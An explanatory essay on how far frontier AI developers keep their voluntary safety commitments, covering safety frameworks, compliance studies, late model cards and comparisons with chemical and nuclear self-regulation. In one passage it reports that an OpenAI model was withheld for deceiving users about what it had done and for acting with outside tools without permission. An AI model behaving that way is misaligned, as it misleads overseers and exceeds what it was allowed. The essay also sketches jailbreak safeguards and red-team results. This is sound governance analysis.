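# Judging whether AI developers will follow their safety commitments

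## What have AI developers promised, and what does it take to keep a promise?

AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about the dangers of their most capable AI systems: which tests they will run on a new model, how they will protect it from theft and misuse, and when they will withhold it. Most of these promises began as voluntary. The companies wrote them, interpret them, and can usually amend them. The companies also supply much of the evidence on whether they keep them. Outsiders such as legislators and investors therefore have to predict whether a company will do what it promised, even when that is slow or expensive. Whether the promises would make AI safe if every company kept them is a separate question.

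The promises cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and mostly concern catastrophic risks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could result in at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Developers worry chiefly about models that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, carry out or assist serious cyberattacks, or escape the control of the people running them.

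### Joint pledges and company frameworks

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts; to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model); and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The list was short and general, and it did not set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

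That September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was more specific. It was the first safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its frontier models. The policy centered on an if-then commitment, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote the policy. If a model reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, the company would have to put a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It wrote out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

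OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. If a deployed model's capabilities were rated above "Medium", OpenAI was to add safeguards until the risk fell to that level. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which set thresholds called critical capability levels. By Alaga and colleagues' count, 13 more companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul that month, promising to produce frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

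The frameworks have kept changing since. The current version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but in May 2026 it added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

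On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed another joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to set up four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government's scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, which Trump created by executive order that June, is also voluntary,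 according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### What a safety framework contains

Frameworks usually have four parts, which Alaga and colleagues label risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. For biological weapons, a developer identifies the risk by first describing how the harm might come about. For example, a model might guide someone with modest resources and little expertise through making a pathogen. The developer then decides how capable a model would have to be for this danger to be unacceptable. To assess the risk, the developer runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a given model is that capable.

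Mitigation is the list of safeguards that must follow if it does. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against this danger included tighter protection of the weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers. This part of a framework usually also contains red lines, which are points at which the developer must stop scaling up or deploying a model until it has worked out how to make the model safe. Governance covers who sees the test results, who checks that staff are following the framework, and how an employee can report that they are not.

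Whether a company keeps its word depends mostly on that last part. The wording of the thresholds also matters, because nobody can show that a company broke an if-then commitment without knowing whether the condition was met. Anthropic found its own pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models came close to a threshold, and Anthropic could not tell from the available tests whether they had crossed it.

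One of these thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards), Anthropic had put that model below the same threshold and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Even so, an outsider would struggle to say on which day the threshold was met.

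### Kinds of commitment

Promises to publish a document are among the easier ones to keep and to check. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in use. Anyone can read Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, but they cannot easily check how candid it is, especially as the company may redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons.

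A promise to run a test is harder to verify. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months. The dates are easy to check if the company discloses them, but the quality of the tests is harder to check. In a review of the policy's first year, published in its log of versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These techniques help a model perform at its best, for example by having it reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts. A test without them can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' abilities was low.

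Security standards demand much more work, and outsiders see little of it. For example, Anthropic's plans for meeting its ASL-3 Security Standard included requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeping its offices for surveillance equipment. Anthropic reasonably kept the description general to avoid weakening its defences, but this means readers must take a good deal on trust. Every security standard is designed to stop particular attackers, so readers also need to check which ones it covers.

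A pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready, is likely to cost a developer the most. The Seoul signatories made one when they agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. A company can also decide to pause without having promised to. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, which is roughly how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. It also reports that no security incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the delay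 could grow if the company is not satisfied by January, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, and the delay is real evidence that the company is willing to give something up, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a threshold obliged it to stop at a time it had not chosen. Amodei also announced a trial rule: after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The waiting period is fixed, whatever the state of the safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible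 and undesirable", then adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. He gives no threshold for this, so it would be hard to hold him to it.

Commitments also differ in how binding they are. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One target was to build, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. That counts in the company's favour, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. Missing the date would not have broken a promise, because Anthropic had promised only to report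 its progress openly.

### A rubric for judging the frameworks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, of the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), designed their rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could compare frameworks. It has seven criteria in three categories, and graders mark each criterion from A to F. Effectiveness is whether a framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it. Its two criteria are credibility (how good the reasons and evidence behind the framework are) and robustness (how well it allows for surprises and failed safeguards). Adherence, which has three criteria, is whether the company will follow the framework. Assurance is whether third parties can vouch for both effectiveness and adherence, and its two criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

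Alaga and colleagues make the criteria less abstract by breaking them into 21 indicators: seven for effectiveness, nine for adherence and five for assurance. The nine adherence indicators follow.

| Criterion | Indicator | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty | How hard are the promised measures to carry out? |
| Feasibility | Competence | Does the company have the knowledge, skills and experience in-house? |
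| Feasibility | Resources | Does the company set aside enough time, money and talent? |
| Compliance | Ownership | Is it clear who has to implement the framework? |
| Compliance | Incentives | Do those people have reasons to comply, such as rewards or penalties? |
| Compliance | Monitoring | Does the company track whether they are complying? |
| Compliance | Oversight | Does a specific person or team supervise the implementation? |
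| Empowerment | Access to resources | Can the people doing the work get the resources they need? |
| Empowerment | Autonomy | Can they work without interference from, say, the product team? |

Some of these are similar but distinct. "Resources" means what the company allocates, while "access to resources" means what reaches the people doing the work, who may have a generous budget but wait months for approval to spend it. Monitoring differs from oversight because a company could collect plenty of data on compliance without making anybody answerable for acting on it. Alaga and colleagues recommend that the overseers be different people from the implementers, to avoid a conflict of interest.

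To judge how difficult a promise is to keep, they suggest checking whether the necessary science and technology exist now or will exist by the time the commitment is due, and whether anyone else has already done the same thing.

### Good on paper, hard to keep

A framework can earn a high mark for effectiveness and a low one for adherence because a grader assessing credibility assumes that the company will do everything in the document. A more demanding document may therefore look better, even though companies may be less likely to follow it. Alaga and colleagues mention that an ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. Such a rule might score very well on credibility, but it is hard to imagine a commercial developer following it.

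To illustrate how demanding safeguards above ASL-3 might become, Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Such levels would have been easy to follow but would have given little protection. Instead, the company separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. This change probably makes the remaining commitments easier to keep, but a good record of keeping them would be weaker evidence of safety than it would have been under the old policy.

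### How a commitment fails

A developer can fail to deliver on a commitment because it can't meet it, chooses not to, reads the wording narrowly, or rewrites it. The reason matters for prediction because more staff may fix an inability but won't fix unwillingness. Anthropic's review of its first year contains a small example of each. Anthropic judged that all of them posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise, but the company was reviewing itself.

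The policy mentioned a safety buffer, a margin meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a model's training had scaled up a further sixfold. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that margin, and it explained that its techniques could not yet predict that far ahead with confidence. It had promised something that the science could not yet deliver. One round of evaluations also ran three days past the three-month interval, which looks more like a choice, because the extra time let the staff improve the tests. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with others that it thought were better. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should have amended the policy first, but it adopted the reading that let it go ahead without an amendment.

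Anthropic then changed the text to allow six months between evaluations and clear up the ambiguity. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, as Anthropic argued, and the company was open about its reason for the change. It made a more consequential edit in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the ASL-3 Security Standard had explicitly excluded only those insiders who were both highly sophisticated and controlled by a state. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state, which left Anthropic with fewer kinds of attacker to defend against.

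The GovAI rubric covers these failures unevenly. Inability falls under feasibility. Unwillingness falls under compliance, or under empowerment if the staff are willing but someone else overrules them. Narrow reading is mostly a matter of clear drafting, which the rubric treats as part of transparency. No adherence indicator covers rewriting. "Revisions" is one of the 21 indicators, but it counts as a sign of robustness, so regular updates improve a framework's grade. There are good reasons to reward updates, because the tests and the threats change every few months. But a grader using only the nine adherence indicators could give full marks to a company that dropped the commitments it was about to miss and met the rest.

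## How well have companies kept voluntary safety commitments so far?

A forecast should start with what companies have done about their past promises. The 2023 pledges to the White House have the fullest record, because 16 companies eventually signed them and researchers have since scored all 16.

### The White House commitments

Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledge's eight commitments covered testing, protecting model weights, reporting publicly, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-made audio and images, researching risks to society, and using AI on society's greatest problems.

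The pledge did not define what would count as keeping it, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and scored the companies on them. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

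The researchers searched what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned one point for each indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledge.

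The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven got no points for it, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two of the three points each. The body of the paper also gives the overall average as 53.3% and the average for protecting model weights as 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figures in the abstract.

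The overall average doesn't show how well frontier developers did, because the signatories included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is something else. The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and averaged 74%. That is a better starting figure, but it combines easy promises with hard ones. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave) had covered every risk named in the pledge. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. That indicator is the closest to what GovAI calls empowerment, and the top scorer overall missed it.

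### Why disclosure is an imperfect measure of conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero might still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and they may not be free to publish what they have told a government. They also put documents in hard-to-find parts of their websites or take them down. Some commitments barely apply to some signatories. A company that mostly uses other people's models has few model weights to protect, but still scored zero for not describing how it protects them.

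For these reasons, 17% probably underestimates how often companies protected their weights, but it does reflect how little outsiders could confirm. At least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. And the scores cannot show whether the pledge changed what a company did.

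A company could do little and still keep its promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices for the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the first year of the pledge for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* and judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but not for reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said the wording was so vague that even a scheme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

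He also noted that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledge specifically mentions. Meta replied that it did not test for this but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which are arguably a step towards self-copying.

Companies have generally become less open since Wang and colleagues collected their evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and seven of them did worse the second time. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% to 30%. The index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, so a lower score doesn't mean that a company has broken a safety promise, but it does mean outsiders have less evidence for judging whether it has.

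### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, which was one of the easier kinds of promise to keep.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists companies' published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, four companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and the list included frameworks from 12 of the 20. Ten of the 12 were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI had published only a draft. Of the other six original signatories, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's device.

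Companies do worse on a stricter test. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, checked whether the original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment and found that ten of the 16 had not. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), drawing on the same tracker, listed six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. These figures are compatible with METR's list if the partial cases are companies that published a framework but omitted something they had promised. Meta and xAI, for example, are both on METR's list and among the Midas Project's failures.

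Roughly 60% of the original signatories published a framework by about the deadline, and under 40% delivered everything they had promised. Every large American developer with a leading model published at least a draft. The deadline seems to have had most of its effect by March, since the total was still 12 in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). By the summer of 2026, with legal deadlines approaching in the United States and the European Union, the five largest frontier developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these still had "weak teeth".

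Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to company documents described by Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

### Late and missing system cards

When a company has promised to report on its new models, outsiders can check at each release whether it has done so. Leading developers usually publish a system card alongside a frontier model, but for some models several have published one late or not at all.

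Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only later, describing the first release as experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Both companies were judging which releases need a report, and the White House pledge gave them wide discretion. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A developer could therefore release a very capable model and fairly argue that the pledge did not apply. Google's argument that the release was experimental is less persuasive, because the public could already use the model.

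Grok 4 is a clearer case. xAI released it in July 2025 without a system card and did not answer questions about whether one existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but in Seoul it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards, which nobody outside the company could answer at the time. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

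A year later the company, now called SpaceXAI, was quicker but still late. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and *Model Drop*, from the newsletter Handy AI, noted that there was no model card at launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. It includes tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks and of its knowledge of dangerous biology, which the company judged to be below its threshold. SpaceXAI writes that the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful.

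A six-day delay is much better than a six-week one, but customers were already using Grok 4.5 during those six days, so nobody outside the company could have used the card to object to its release beforehand. OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused it of failing to publish risk assessments for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

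A developer that publishes a model card late has broken a promise about disclosure, but it may still have run the tests. Publishing on time doesn't show that the tests were good either. Still, a company that misses an easy, visible deadline gives outsiders less reason to trust it with harder promises when they can't see whether it keeps them.

One decision that required a sacrifice from a developer is more encouraging. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of problems its researchers had found in testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

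Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, and it shows that internal tests can change a commercial decision. But the faults Jain described would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An if-then commitment may require a company to withhold a model because it is so capable, even though it works very well and customers want it. That is harder, and there is much less evidence about whether companies will do it, partly because developers have rewritten or withdrawn some of their pause commitments.

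### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have made voluntary safety promises for much longer. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

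Members of the association had to accept Responsible Care's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their pollution but did not say by how much. Each company set its own targets and submitted a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. For more than a decade, these assessments did not require outside verification. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

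*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, tested whether the programme worked using emissions data that American factories must report by law. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare members with non-members without penalising a firm for being large or for making a product that is dirty to manufacture.

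The study found that firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main comparison, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant under a method that controls for fixed differences between firms, in large part because that estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could have pointed to their own cleaner plants as proof that the programme was working.

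One difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution joined to get help, members would look bad even if the programme did some good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't change what its Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if a company that learns to run one plant more cleanly applies the lesson to its others.

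Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. They also estimated that membership raised pollution relative to the size of the plant's operations by 15.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because their earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

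Membership could plausibly make a company behave worse because it improves the company's reputation without requiring better conduct. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance because a member can show after an accident that it was following accepted practice. Membership may also help companies avoid new legislation. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that avoiding costly government intervention was one of the association's stated reasons for creating the programme.

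Third-party certification, which the association made compulsory in 2005, may have helped. Members' emissions then fell relative to those of other chemical plants, according to preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). But members still polluted more than non-members, and the yearly rate at which their emissions fell did not change significantly compared with other plants.

The programme also seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied workplace accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and in the version they later published they found that membership made accidents less likely. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

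None of these studies directly measured whether companies kept their commitments. A chemical company could follow the codes and still pollute more, because the codes set no limit on pollution. The studies are relevant to AI mainly because they show what happens when companies share the credit for a promise and nobody checks which ones kept it. The White House and Seoul pledges are closely similar in that respect. The worst AI harms would also be more like pollution than factory accidents, because they would fall mostly on people outside the company.

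### Inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants. King and Lenox cite research by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Besides using persuasion, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

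The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Nearly every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no comparable non-members, and the regulator was active throughout. Researchers therefore can't easily separate the effect of INPO's inspections from the effect of the law.

The two industries differed in several ways that matter for AI.

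| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House and Seoul pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | A regulator that could close a plant | None |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | INPO's own teams | Companies mostly report on themselves |
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 in the study | Far fewer | 16 to 20 |
| Competition | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense among frontier developers |
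| Shared cost of a disaster | Mainly reputation | Reputation and part of the compensation | Mainly reputation |

The last row needs some explanation. American law requires all nuclear operators to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any one reactor exceed its operator's insurance, so each has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. AI developers have no such arrangement. A disaster at one company would probably damage the others' reputations and bring stricter laws, as Bhopal did for chemical companies, but a rival might also gain the customers that company lost.

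AI has one clear advantage over the chemical industry because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Inspecting all of them would be practical, and each has a large stake in the industry's reputation. Competition makes the nuclear comparison less encouraging. An electricity company that closed a reactor for repairs in the 1980s did not have to fear that a competitor would overtake it technologically, whereas AI developers often give that fear as their reason for not slowing down.

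AI commitments are also harder to study than chemical emissions. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same way, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier developers choose many of their own tests and publish the results in different forms. The disasters their frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a company could neglect its safeguards for years without visible harm.

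King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate a company and punish it. The nuclear industry's INPO had a regulator behind it that could do both. The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but creates no legal duty, which would bring AI closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program after 2005 than to INPO. Until someone can punish a developer for what the auditors find, a forecaster should give more weight to Responsible Care's record than to INPO's.

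## Can the commitments be met at all?

Even a well-intentioned company will break a commitment that nobody knows how to meet. Alaga and colleagues warn that a developer may rely heavily on a safeguard and then find itself unable to implement it. Their three tests of difficulty are whether the necessary science and technology exist, whether they will exist in time, and whether anyone else has already done the same thing.

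The second test is hard to apply because an if-then commitment has no fixed date. It falls due when a model becomes capable enough, so faster progress in AI brings the deadline forward. A forecaster has to estimate both when the safeguard will be ready and when a model will need it. Some commitments in a framework can also be much easier to meet than others, so it helps to consider them one at a time, starting with the easiest.

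### Publishing a report

A promise to publish a safety report passes all three tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law clause by clause and judged its transparency requirements the most "build-ready" part. Congress could start from the reports that leading developers already publish and from the formats in Californian and European rules. When a developer publishes a report weeks late, as xAI did with Grok 4, outsiders can therefore rule out technical difficulty and look for the cause in its staffing or priorities.

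Publishing a risk assessment is easier than reaching a firm conclusion in one. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure several of the dangers OpenAI wants companies to assess, including loss of control over AI and AI that speeds up its own development. A developer can keep its promise to publish an assessment even if all it can honestly report is that it doesn't know how serious the danger is. Writing the report may still help the company. Anthropic found that preparing a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 helped its own staff understand the risks.

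### Blocking help with biological weapons

Anthropic's promise to build those safeguards was much harder to keep. The safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required Anthropic to make such models robust against persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic did not have good enough tools for this when it wrote the first version in 2023. It developed the main tools, its classifiers, to comply with the policy.

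Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built these protections. Staff first wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, legitimate ones that come close to dangerous ones, and clearly harmless ones. They used it to generate artificial examples of each kind, then trained separate language models on the examples to block dangerous exchanges as they happen.

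Anthropic also narrowed the problem. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over many conversations. Anthropic therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards reliably and repeatedly, and did not try to stop users from extracting a single, widely available fact. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These limits made the commitment easier to meet, but they also mean Anthropic was promising less than a reader might assume from the threshold alone.

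Classifiers miss some attacks, so Anthropic added other defences. Slower systems review past conversations, using more computing power than is practical in a live product. Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, and specialist firms look for them on public forums and black markets. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic uses a model to generate many similar attacks and trains a classifier to block them. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

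All of this took work from people across the company. Engineers had to run the classifiers inside Anthropic's products without making them too slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and vetted organisations that wanted exemptions for legitimate research. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms needed equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led the 2026 rewrite, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Many of the people whose help was needed had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

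Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The weights are very large, so a low enough limit would make copying them slow and give the company time to notice. Anthropic described this control as preliminary when it activated ASL-3.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible" and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. Anthropic was judging its own work, but outside tests broadly support its conclusion for safeguards against misuse. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of frontier models and found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. It broke some quickly and cheaply, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used common attacks, so a more inventive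 attacker might have succeeded. Still, at least two developers have now built safeguards that withstand common attacks, so the commitment passes the third test.

The result also counts against a claim in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote in 2025 for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They observed that protections against jailbreaking tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, and saw no principled reason to expect this to change. This seems to have changed for some models within about a year.

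### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without knowing whether it had to. Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the standard, did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to dangerous weapons. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required ASL-3.

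Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that staff can run quickly and easily. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. When a model failed such tests, a developer could make a good argument that the risk was low, but it can't make that argument when a model passes. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high, though, because a person who gets correct answers from a model may still fail at long and difficult practical work.

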